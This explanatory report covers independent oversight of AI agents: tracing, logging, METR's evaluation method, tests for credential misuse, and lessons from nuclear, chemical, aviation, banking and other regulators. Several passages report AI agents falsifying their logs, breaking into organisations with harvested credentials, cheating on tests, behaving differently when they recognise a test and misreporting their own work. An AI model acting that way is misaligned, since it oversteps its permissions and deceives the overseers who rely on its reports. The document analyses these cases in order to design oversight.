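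Some of this exists already. A bank knows whose account an agent is using because it verified the customer's identity. Many other sites use standard login systems, though some of their accounts can be traced only to a pseudonym. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) distinguishes local identifiers, which work only within one provider's systems, from global ones, which work anywhere on the internet. The wholesaler would need a global identifier to recognise an agent registered elsewhere.

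*Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) describes a way to trace agents without registering them all. An investigator plants a distinctive marker, called a canary, in text that the agent will read. The company running the agent searches its records for the marker and finds the account behind it. Simple word-based canaries worked almost perfectly in tests where nobody was trying to avoid detection. For hostile users, the paper describes canaries that survive paraphrasing and can't be filtered out without making the agent worse at its task. The method works only if a company keeps records and agrees to search them. The wholesaler would also have needed a canary in its order system before the accident.

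### Logs, registers and ways to undo an action

| Tool | Purpose | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Identity binding | Links an agent to a person or company | Ordinary logins do this on many sites, but not between agents |
| Agent ID | Identifies one running agent and its permissions | Mostly proposals; NIST is studying agent identity |
| Certificate | Vouches for an agent's properties | Voluntary private schemes such as AIUC-1 |
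| Activity log | Records what an agent read and did | Developers and deployers keep their own |
| Register | Lists agents and who answers for them | No general official register; researchers have catalogued 30 products |
| Approval or blocking step | Lets a person or program stop an action | In use, but some products omit it |
| Rollback | Reverses an action | Possible for many databases, impossible for a leaked file |

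*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) finds that infrastructure for detecting and remedying harmful behaviour is less mature than other infrastructure. Yet those tools could help soonest. Chan and colleagues point out that an ID is useful only if other parties recognise it, while an approval step or a rollback helps even the first company that installs it.

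Some of the agents in the Hugging Face attack falsified their logs, so logs need protection from the agents they describe. METR argued in October that companies should treat the tools for observing agents as security-critical infrastructure. Comparing an agent's log with the records of the system it interacted with, such as a wholesaler's database, would also expose false entries.

Registers are harder to design because a company can start a thousand agents in a minute. Fernández Ashman and Bieńkiewicz compare agents to ships, but a ship takes months to build. A register of products and the companies responsible for them would be easier to manage than one of every instance.

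Software can also stop an action before it happens. METR's *Notes* describe a monitor that checks each action an agent tries to take during a test and can block it. The monitor's designers list what would have to be true for it to work and the gaps in their evidence.

### Privacy and custody of the records

A full log of the holiday agent's work would include passport details, card numbers, travel dates and perhaps a medical condition. The developer or deployer could keep the log without creating a new copy, since it already has much of the data, but either could be the company under investigation. If a government archive held the log, officials could see what people ask their agents to do. Chan and colleagues suggest that a trusted intermediary could hold identity information, although any such organisation would attract thieves, as METR has attracted hackers.

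Dividing the records would limit the damage from a theft. Companies could keep the logs, an intermediary could keep the identities, and an investigator could match the two only with a court order or after a serious incident.

Deleting logs quickly would also protect privacy, but it would make investigations harder. OpenAI and Anthropic both relied on records more than a month old to work out what their agents had done. Much of that evidence would have been lost if they had deleted their logs after 30 days.

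### METR's method

On 14 October 2026, METR set out its approach to assessing the risk of losing control of AI. METR first surveys the developer's internal record of misbehaviour by its models, then asks whether that record understates the risk.

The summer's incidents illustrate why an evaluator needs both steps. An evaluator who surveyed OpenAI's records on 1 July would have found the message board and the alert of 27 June. The same survey of Anthropic's recorded misbehaviour would have missed the April break-in, because nobody at the company had noticed it. By then asking how many test runs anyone had read, the evaluator could have discovered that Anthropic's clean record was very weak evidence of good behaviour.

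METR asks for transcripts, including those from training, and for checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different stages. *we need 3rd party training run assessments* argues that examining only the finished model will not be enough to detect scheming, in which a model hides its aims from its developer. It proposes that outsiders also examine what the training rewarded and how the developer responded to warning signs. Apollo Research gives the example of a misaligned model that tries to poison the training of its successor, which could happen long before any release.

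METR also asks for enough access to AI models to process about 400 million input tokens a minute, or roughly 300 million English words. Keeping up with that would take about 1.2 million people reading 250 words a minute, so AI models must do most of the reading.

If each of the 141,006 test runs that Anthropic reviewed was 100,000 tokens long, models could read all of them, about 14 billion tokens, in 35 minutes at METR's requested rate. If the models flagged all six runs in which Claude reached real organisations, but wrongly flagged 1% of the others, people would have 1,416 transcripts to check. At ten minutes each, that would take one person 236 hours, or about six weeks of full-time work.

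The evaluator would probably have to use the developer's own models to review transcripts, since few companies would send confidential transcripts to a rival. Those models might overlook the kinds of misconduct they are prone to themselves. To check for this, the evaluator could hide known cases of misconduct among the transcripts and count how many the models find.

### Models that behave differently when tested

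Some safety tests consist only of questions about what a model would do. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) argue that these questionnaires are inadequate for agents, which can carry out the behaviour they are asked about. A model might answer that it would never use a stolen password and then use one when a task depends on it.

One problem with realistic tests is that models increasingly recognise them as tests. METR's *Notes* describe a study in which AI investigators explored 19 tests of alignment and 36 of capability. Recent models were better at telling the alignment tests from the capability tests, often because an environment looked fake or a task looked like a trap.

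Agents can behave differently when they recognise a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it into cheating. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line only reduced Fable 5.1's rate from 57% to 53%. Across a wider set of such traps, Fable 5.2 cheated about a third as often as Opus 5.5, but on an ordinary coding task with a flawed grader the two seemed about equally dishonest. A customer who saw only the trap results could choose Fable 5.2 for an advantage that might not exist in real work. peralice spent only a couple of days on the work and calls it very tentative.

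Tests can also make a model look worse than it is. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar situations during real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for improved its score substantially, and telling it a false purpose lowered its score. This is compatible with peralice's result, because the line added in that experiment also hinted at what the test measured.

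Developers often report how frequently models recognise that they are being tested, but not how this affects their behaviour. Anthropic's reviewers found that awareness of being tested shaped a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company says little about whether this made the model's behaviour look better or worse, or by how much.

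An evaluator can partly correct for the problem by running each test with and without such hints and publishing both figures. Comparing test results with records of real use is even better. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes combining fixed tests, simulated deployment, audits that try to provoke bad behaviour, and monitoring of training and internal use, because each method has weaknesses. Outsiders can run some of the fixed tests on their own but need the company's help with nearly everything else.

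### Agents beyond the checkers' reach

IDs and registers would reveal little about agents that never leave the developer's own computers. Outsiders can study these agents only from inside the company, and so far few do. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months at OpenAI. They will look for models that try to undermine their own safeguards, or those of their successors, during training, testing and internal use.

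Agents built on downloadable weights are harder to oversee. Anyone can run them on private hardware, where no developer keeps a log or searches for canaries, and the person running the agent can remove its ID. The best remaining option is to check agents when they try to use other systems. Chan and colleagues suggest that a certification system could warn others not to deal with agents that lack certain safeguards, much as browsers flag insecure websites. That would work against an agent that needs a bank to deal with it, but not against one that sends fraudulent emails or breaks into systems.

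Qualified staff are scarce even where access is good. *The situation we are in* quotes a METR statement that independent evaluators and the developers' own safety teams feel "woefully under-resourced" for the pace of AI. They struggle to build tests fast enough or to answer all the safety claims that developers make. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities most relevant to automating AI research are also getting harder to measure.

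Models can change before a report on them appears, or soon after. METR's review of Anthropic's automated research, published on 5 November, reached a conclusion about the models of 15 July, just over 16 weeks earlier. An earlier post by peralice described how models often keep cheating when a test is obvious, and four days later Fable 5.2 appeared to break the pattern. Reports on fast-changing models are therefore most useful when they examine things that last longer than one model, such as how the company monitors its agents.

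### Access and evidence

Giving evaluators access does not ensure that they will produce useful results, as the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) suggests. Anthropic says it aims for evaluators to understand its systems as well as the company does. But Anthropic overlooked the April break-in for months, and an evaluator with the same understanding would have missed it too.

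Cotra points out that there is no settled way to measure whether an AI system would try to undermine human control. Good scores on a developer's alignment tests may only show that training taught the model to pass them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project in which Transluce staff will work inside OpenAI to review how well the company's tests capture deception, manipulation and cheating. The review could be more useful than another set of scores because it would help outsiders decide how far to trust the scores OpenAI publishes.

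### What a written rule can say

Until better methods exist, a checker could do little to verify compliance with a rule that agents must be aligned. Rules about observable actions are more practical. They can require approval before an agent spends money, a log that the agent cannot alter, or the same behaviour whether or not the agent thinks it is being tested. Anthropic already asks for this consistency in Claude's constitution, and a checker can test it with paired runs like peralice's.

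A draft rule might forbid an agent from using credentials (passwords, keys and anything else that opens an account) that it was not given. Such a rule would address a real danger. According to *the perilous state of frontier ai*, one of the Claude models in Anthropic's review harvested a security firm's credentials and used them to reach further systems.

A checker could test the bookkeeping agent in four steps:

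1. Ask it to correct an invoice, using a login that can read invoices but not change them.
2. Leave an administrator's password in a shared folder where the agent is likely to find it.
3. Make the password a decoy that alerts the checker when anyone uses it, so that the result does not depend on the agent's own log.
4. Repeat the task 1,000 times with different wording, and count the alerts.

If the checker sees no alerts, the true rate of breaches is probably below 0.3% (the upper limit at 95% confidence). An agent that faced this temptation a million times could still break the rule up to 3,000 times. If breaches happened once in 141,006 runs, the checker would need about 420,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing one. The checker should therefore also search records of real work, comparing every credential an agent used with a list of those it was given. A simple program can do this if the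 deployer keeps such a list.

The wording causes more trouble than the counting:

| What the agent does | Does it break the draft rule? | Is that the right answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the administrator's password from the shared folder | Yes | Yes |
| Uses one of five keys in a folder after the user says "everything you need is in there" | Unclear | Depends on what the user meant |
| Finds and uses a password while testing a client's defences, with the client's consent | Yes | No |
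| Creates a new administrator account for itself | Unclear | It should count as a breach |
| Breaks in through a software flaw, without a password | No | No |
| Deletes 40,000 genuine orders with a valid login | No | No, if the rule is meant to prevent serious harm |

An exception for security testing would have to name the systems the agent may attack, because the break-ins at OpenAI and Anthropic began in tests of hacking ability.

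An agent's intent is also hard to judge from outside. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* separates ordinary errors from strategic misconduct, such as exploiting a loophole or concealing information. But an agent that confuses two similarly named keys and an agent that searches for a forbidden one may leave the same line in a log. A checker could read each agent's reasoning to tell them apart, but peralice found Fable 5.2 misreporting the numbers in its own code, so that reasoning may be false too. It would be simpler to record both as breaches and consider intent only when deciding how to respond.

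A better draft would let an agent log in only to systems listed for its task, using only credentials listed for it by someone entitled to grant access. The deployer could enforce most of this by keeping passwords in separate software that logs in for the agent and refuses anything not on the list. A checker could then inspect that software, which does not behave differently when it detects a test. The agent might still find a password elsewhere, so the decoy test would remain necessary. The wholesaler's orders would need another rule, perhaps one requiring approval for any deletion above a set size, and whoever writes it would have to decide whether 40,000 separate deletions count as one.

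## What comparable bodies achieved in other industries

Advocates of outside oversight often appeal to older industries. An article in Fortune (2026) welcoming the FRONTIER Act claims that every transformative technology eventually develops inspectors, auditors, insurers and regulators separate from the companies that created it. This is broadly true, but these institutions have had very uneven results, and many came late. Brundage and colleagues note that outside scrutiny of products such as cars, aircraft and food often began only after a major disaster.

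To judge what an institution achieved, researchers need some idea of what would have happened without it. They can compare companies inside and outside the system in chemicals and auditing, but mostly can't in nuclear power and aviation. The evidence that the nuclear and aviation institutions work is therefore weaker than their strong reputations suggest.

### Nuclear power

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. America's nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) later that year. A panel set up by President Carter had recommended it, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). One company's accident hurt the whole industry. Wallace (2011), in *Creation of Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO)*, counts 100 cancelled plants and 32 years without a new licence.

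INPO has no legal powers. Its inspectors, many of them experienced plant operators, visit each plant to watch the crew at work and examine training and management. By 2011 they were inspecting 104 reactors at 66 sites every two years, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Spill panel seeks overhaul of safety culture, regulation*. The public does not see the results, but Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power* describes an annual closed session in which rival chief executives see all the plants ranked from best to worst.

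The utilities also have a financial stake in one another's safety. Under American law, every reactor owner must contribute if an accident at any plant causes more damage than that plant's own insurance covers. Devanney, a blogger who is scathing about the federal regulator, writes that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance.

INPO has the backing of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses reactors and can close them. King and Lenox record in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that INPO had twice shown its assessment of a plant to the commission, and that one of these cases ended in a shutdown. INPO criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987 the commission closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then wrote to the owner's board of directors,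 and the company's two most senior executives soon left.

The fullest account of the nuclear industry's self-regulation is Rees's *Hostages of Each Other*, which calls it a surprising success. Rees conducted well over a hundred interviews and found that safety practices before the Three Mile Island accident had been appalling. This account fits a presidential commission's finding, quoted in World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety*, that the industry had greatly reduced emergency reactor shutdowns and cut radiation accident rates to a sixth of their 1980s level.

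The commission was right to credit INPO only "in part". Every American nuclear utility joined, so there are no non-members to compare them with. The government also tightened its rules and enforcement after the accident, as The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* describes, and operators gained decades of experience.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission also keeps its own staff at the plants. It had resident inspectors at some sites before 1979 and extended the practice to all of them afterwards. Each site usually has two inspectors, who can go anywhere without notice and normally have to leave within seven years so that they don't grow too close to the people they inspect. In the essay *send them in*, Leicht proposes something similar for AI, with third-party staff who would read a developer's internal messages and logs and ask to speak to its executives.

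Gyges's objection that six METR employees can't follow everything at Anthropic would apply to resident inspectors too, since several hundred people work at a typical plant. But the company can't send the inspectors away, and they can call in specialists. They can still miss a great deal. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. The corrosion had gone on for years while inspectors worked at the site.

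The comparison between nuclear power and AI agents is weakest on competition and speed of change. American utilities mostly sold electricity in separate regions, so they could share safety methods without losing customers, and a reactor changes little from year to year. When people suggested a version of INPO for oil drilling, the Oil & Gas Journal pointed to more varied technology, antitrust law and trade secrets as obstacles, all of which also apply to AI developers.

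### Chemicals

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. By 1990 only 14% of Americans had a favourable opinion of the chemical industry, down from 30% a decade earlier, and most did not distinguish one company from another. In 1989 the industry's main trade association launched Responsible Care, a programme that all of its roughly 180 members had to adopt.

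King and Lenox explain that the programme contained more than 100 management practices but set no targets for results. A company could meet the requirement to keep reducing waste just by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and nobody from outside had to verify the answers. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association had never expelled a member for failing to comply.

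King and Lenox used official data on toxic emissions to compare members' factories with those of non-members. Heavier polluters were more likely to be members, and members improved no faster than non-members and, if anything, more slowly. In some later comparisons, membership raised the toxicity of a plant's air pollution by 7% to 9% relative to non-members, while the average for all plants was falling by about 6% a year.

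This evidence is better than any for INPO, though companies chose whether to join, and non-members may have copied some of the programme's good ideas. King and Lenox suggest that a shared code can act as a "smoke screen". When each company responds to public pressure in its own way, outsiders can more easily tell the serious ones from the rest. A shared code makes companies look alike and gives a careless one something to point to after an accident. The White House accord's loose terms on auditors carry the same risk.

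The trade association began requiring certification by outside auditors in the mid-2000s, so these results describe the early, self-assessed version of Responsible Care.

### When an industry disciplines its own members

| | INPO | Responsible Care in the 1990s |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 26 utilities (2011) | About 180 companies |
| Who checks them | INPO's inspectors | Each company checks itself |
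| Pressure on weak members | A ranking in front of other chief executives, and insurance | Advice and gentle persuasion |
| Public power | A regulator that acts on INPO's warnings | Pollution laws, with no formal link to the code |
| Result | Large improvement, with no comparison group | No faster improvement than non-members |

Both industries had suffered a notorious accident, after which the public blamed every company for the failure of one. Nash finds that trade associations impose environmental codes only in industries that people distrust or consider unsafe. A shared bad reputation therefore seems enough to make companies write a code, but not to make them follow it. The important differences seem to be inspection and a regulator to back the inspectors. The small number of utilities probably helped too, since one company in 26 is easier to notice than one in 180. Two cases are too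 few to show which of these mattered most.

*Changing Business as Usual*, a chapter of the 2011 report by the presidential commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, concluded that offshore oil companies would not reduce risk enough without effective government oversight, and that government alone could not reduce it as far as possible. The commission wanted an industry safety body alongside stronger regulation. Oil companies set one up that year, but placed it inside the trade association that lobbies for them.

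Simple arithmetic suggests when companies will pay to police one another. Suppose an accident at one of 26 utilities would cost each of the other 25 utilities $400 million in cancelled projects and higher premiums, and inspections cut the yearly chance of an accident from 1% to 0.5%. To each of those utilities, the inspections are worth

0.005 × $400 million = $2 million a year,

or $50 million a year to all 25. Now suppose that customers would leave the company that had the accident, and each rival would gain $400 million in business. The same inspections would then cost each rival $2 million a year in expected profit.

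One AI developer's failure can bring new restrictions on its rivals, but it can also benefit them. After the attack on Hugging Face, members of Congress proposed a "kill switch" law that would also bind OpenAI's rivals. But a Chinese rival's shares rose sharply after Anthropic had to withdraw two models in June. An industry body for AI would have an interest in disciplining its members only while they feared new restrictions more than they hoped to win one another's customers.

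### Aviation

On 1 December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the ground. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines. Similarly, only the companies involved in the Dutch wholesaler's accident would learn from it.

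The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) funded a confidential reporting system, which NASA has run since 1976. Pilots, mechanics, air traffic controllers and cabin crew report errors and near misses, and NASA removes their names before passing on the lessons. NASA can't punish anyone, which makes it easier to trust. The FAA also normally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reports it within ten days, unless it involved a crime or an accident.

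The National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents. Congress separated it from the Department of Transportation in 1975 so that investigators could freely criticise regulators such as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The board can demand records and testimony, and it decides what to examine. Manufacturers and airlines lend it engineers but do not write its conclusions. The board can't change the rules itself. The FAA must respond to its recommendations but may reject them.

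No comparable body existed to investigate the Hugging Face attack, and OpenAI itself set the limits of the outside investigation. Leicht wants government to be able to send someone into an AI company after an incident to report what happened and what should change.

Flying has become far safer since the 1970s, but simulators, engines and collision warnings improved over the same period, so nobody can say how much of the gain came from incident reporting. The number of reports doesn't show this either, because a rise may mean more errors or more trust in the system. Reports also achieve nothing if nobody acts on them. In January 2025 an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Reagan National Airport, outside Washington, killing 67 people. Investigators then found that data the FAA could have used showed 85 very close encounters between aeroplanes and helicopters near the airport in just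 over three years.

Some of this would transfer well to AI agents, particularly confidentiality. In a survey of the Deepwater Horizon's crew a few weeks before the explosion, 46% thought some colleagues feared reprisals for reporting unsafe conditions, and a developer's staff may have similar fears. The technical side is harder to copy. Flight recorders can survive a crash, and pilots can't rewrite them, whereas OpenAI's agents falsified some of their own logs. An aircraft type may also fly for 30 years, so a lesson about it stays useful much longer than one about a single AI model.

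### Banks and auditors

Amodei's preferred precedent for embedded evaluators is the bank examiner. The US government has examined national banks since the 1860s, and at the largest banks its examiners now work on site all year. They can read any record, remove a bank's executives and order it to stop an unsafe practice. A bank cannot withdraw its examiners' access, whereas Anthropic can withdraw METR's.

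Unlike embedded evaluators, bank examiners also keep their ratings secret, because news of a bad rating could cause a bank run. AI developers face no comparable danger, so the precedent supports giving evaluators deep access but is a poor argument for redacting their reports.

There is good evidence that an examiner's employer affects the examiner's judgements. Federal and state supervisors take turns examining many American banks on a fixed schedule, which lets researchers compare their judgements of the same bank. The economists Sumit Agarwal, David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi found in 2014 that federal supervisors downgraded banks almost twice as often as state supervisors did. Some banks have acted on such differences. Countrywide, a large mortgage lender, switched to a regulator with a reputation for leniency in 2007, a year before its losses forced it to sell itself. Congress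 later abolished that regulator.

Strict examiners may still act too slowly. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved supervisory warnings, about three times the average for similar banks. The Federal Reserve's own review found that supervisors had failed to make the bank fix its problems quickly enough. These supervisors had on-site access and legal power, so giving AI evaluators both would not guarantee a better result.

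Auditors in the United States mostly supervised themselves until 2002, when Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. It did so after the energy company Enron collapsed and it emerged that Enron had paid its auditor large consulting fees. The board's inspectors reopen a sample of finished audits and look for mistakes. A compulsory levy, mainly on public companies, funds the board, so no single audit firm or client can cut off its money.

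Some countries let the board inspect local firms that audited companies listed in America, while others refused, which allowed a comparison between the two groups. In 2016 the accounting researcher Phillip Lamoreaux found that auditors subject to inspection issued more warnings that clients might fail and reported more weaknesses in clients' controls. The countries differed in other ways, so this evidence is weaker than a randomised experiment, but it suggests that auditors are more candid when their work might be inspected.

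China refused for years to let the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board inspect audit firms there. In 2020 Congress threatened to remove companies from American stock exchanges if the board could not inspect their auditors, and in 2022 China let the inspectors in. A similar threat might open foreign AI laboratories to inspection, but only those that need American customers, investors or chips.

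The accounting firm KPMG hired some of the board's staff and obtained confidential lists of the audits the board planned to inspect, for which KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019. In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to abolish the board and give its work to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which already appoints its members and approves its budget. Congress dropped the provision from the final law, but the commission replaced the board's chair that year. The board has survived, with less political protection than its secure income suggests. An AI overseer would start with fewer agreed standards than the board did, because accountants had settled most of theirs long before 2002.

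### The International Atomic Energy Agency

The International Atomic Energy Agency, which OpenAI's leaders once suggested as a model for AI, monitors civilian nuclear material. For its first few decades, it mostly verified what governments told it. Its inspectors counted fuel at the sites a country had declared and checked the seals and cameras they had left there.

Iraq exploited this in the 1980s. Inspectors visited its main nuclear research centre about twice a year and found the declared material in order, while Iraq secretly worked on enriching uranium for a bomb, partly in other buildings at the same centre. The agency discovered the scale of the programme only after the 1991 Gulf War, when the UN Security Council gave inspectors the right to search the whole country.

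In 1997 the International Atomic Energy Agency adopted a stronger model agreement for inspections, the Additional Protocol. Countries that accept it must declare much more, including nuclear research and the manufacture of important equipment. Inspectors can visit undeclared places, usually with 24 hours' notice, and take dust samples to test for traces of uranium or plutonium. More than 140 countries have accepted it. In 2004 South Korea, which had just brought its agreement into force, admitted that its scientists had secretly enriched a small amount of uranium.

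Detection doesn't always lead to compliance. In 1992 tests by the International Atomic Energy Agency indicated that North Korea had produced more plutonium than it admitted. North Korea refused a special inspection and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, far fewer than many people feared in the 1960s, but alliances and the expense of a weapons programme also discouraged countries from building them.

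An inspector who examines only the models and agents on an AI developer's list could be deceived, as Iraq deceived nuclear inspectors. METR tries to avoid this by asking whether a developer's records understate the problem. Physical inspection would be less effective for AI than for nuclear material, because uranium is scarce and leaves physical traces, whereas a thief can copy a model without leaving any. Inspectors could find the large data centres that train frontier models more easily than the smaller ones that can run a stolen copy.

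### Meta's Oversight Board

The closest precedent in the technology industry is the Oversight Board, which judges Meta's decisions about what people may post on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Meta, then called Facebook, announced the board in 2018, when public trust was low after scandals over data and elections, according to Digital Journal. The board's members have become prominent advocates of independent oversight for AI. In *Tying Tech to the Mast*, Nossel (2026) draws on experience as a member to assess what effective AI oversight would require. Two weeks later, the Oversight Board published *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right* (2026). The members know the work well, but the board would become more important if AI companies adopted its model.

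Yoshino and Lemos (2026), two other board members, report in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* that the board has issued more than 200 binding decisions on individual cases. That is about three a month since January 2021, a tiny share of the disputes on platforms with billions of users. The board has also made more than 300 recommendations about Meta's policies, and by its own count Meta has adopted roughly 75% of them at least in part.

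The 75% figure may overstate the board's influence, because it counts minor clarifications the same as major reforms and Meta might have made some of the changes anyway. *The Meta Oversight Board and the Empty Promise of Legitimacy* (Douek, 2024) credits the board with meaningful independence, real reforms and a clearer view of how Meta works, but argues that it has avoided the hardest questions.

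Meta's Oversight Board can overrule the company on a single post, but Meta keeps control of the policies that affect billions of posts. Two cases from September 2026 illustrate this limit. Meta is testing Community Notes, in which users add context to misleading posts, as a possible replacement for professional fact-checkers in 16 Latin American countries. The board warned of harm and urged Meta to keep both (The Straits Times, *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes*, 2026), but Meta is free to refuse. The board also called Meta's rules on AI deepfakes "consistently and fundamentally inadequate" (Bell, *Oversight Board says Meta's rules for AI deepfakes are 'consistently and fundamentally*, 2026).

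The board's funding has a similar weakness. Meta has funded the board's work through 2028 with an irrevocable trust, according to Carozza in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment to Oversight Board With Additional Funding*. Meta can't withdraw that money if members annoy it, but the board will eventually need Meta to pay again. Nick Clegg, one of the board's strongest supporters among Meta's executives, left in 2025, and *Meta isn’t setting its Oversight Board free just yet* reports that the current leadership's commitment is unclear.

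Yoshino and Lemos would give an AI board irrevocable funding, fixed terms, control over its own membership, and standards that the company can't change for convenience. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust appoints a majority of the company's directors, and they find it innovative but too opaque. Its governing agreement is not public, its trustees serve one-year terms, and shareholders can override it in ways that few people understand.

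Meta can restore a post after a few months, but a board that took that long could not undo an agent's break-in or recover leaked data. Such a board would be more useful for interpreting rules, for example by deciding whether "everything you need is in there" allows an agent to use every key in a folder. Published rulings would help developers train their agents and help checkers mark those agents consistently.

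### Which conditions hold for AI agents

INPO began under unusually favourable conditions. It followed a notorious accident, its member companies suffered from one another's failures, a regulator supported it, its members provided steady income, and inspectors could count its results. The AI agent industry only partly meets these conditions.

Measurement may be the hardest to achieve. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of an OpenAI proposal, finds that most of what such a regime needs does not yet exist, including measurement methods and organisations to apply them. A poor measure can also falsely reassure people. BP reported that injuries and spills fell by about 75% between 1999 and 2009. During that period, an explosion at its Texas City refinery killed 15 people because the company had paid more attention to workers'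 individual injuries than to the equipment and procedures that prevent explosions. An AI agent's low rate of cheating on routine tasks could mislead its developer in the same way.

| Condition | Where it mattered | Does it hold for AI agents in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| A visible disaster | Three Mile Island, Bhopal, Enron | Partly. The Hugging Face attack alarmed legislators, but it killed nobody |
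| Peers who suffer from one firm's failure | Reactor owners, who share the cost of accidents | Weakly. New rules could restrict all developers, but rivals can also win the customers of a company in trouble |
| Public power behind the body | The nuclear regulator that acted on INPO's warnings | In the EU since August 2026. In the United States, only through scattered state laws and case-by-case federal action |
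| Secure funding | The levy that pays for audit oversight | For some public offices. Private evaluators rely on donors, fees or free use of developers' models |
| Measurable safety | Emergency reactor shutdowns, toxic emissions | For simple rules, such as which passwords an agent may use. Not for the chance of a catastrophe |
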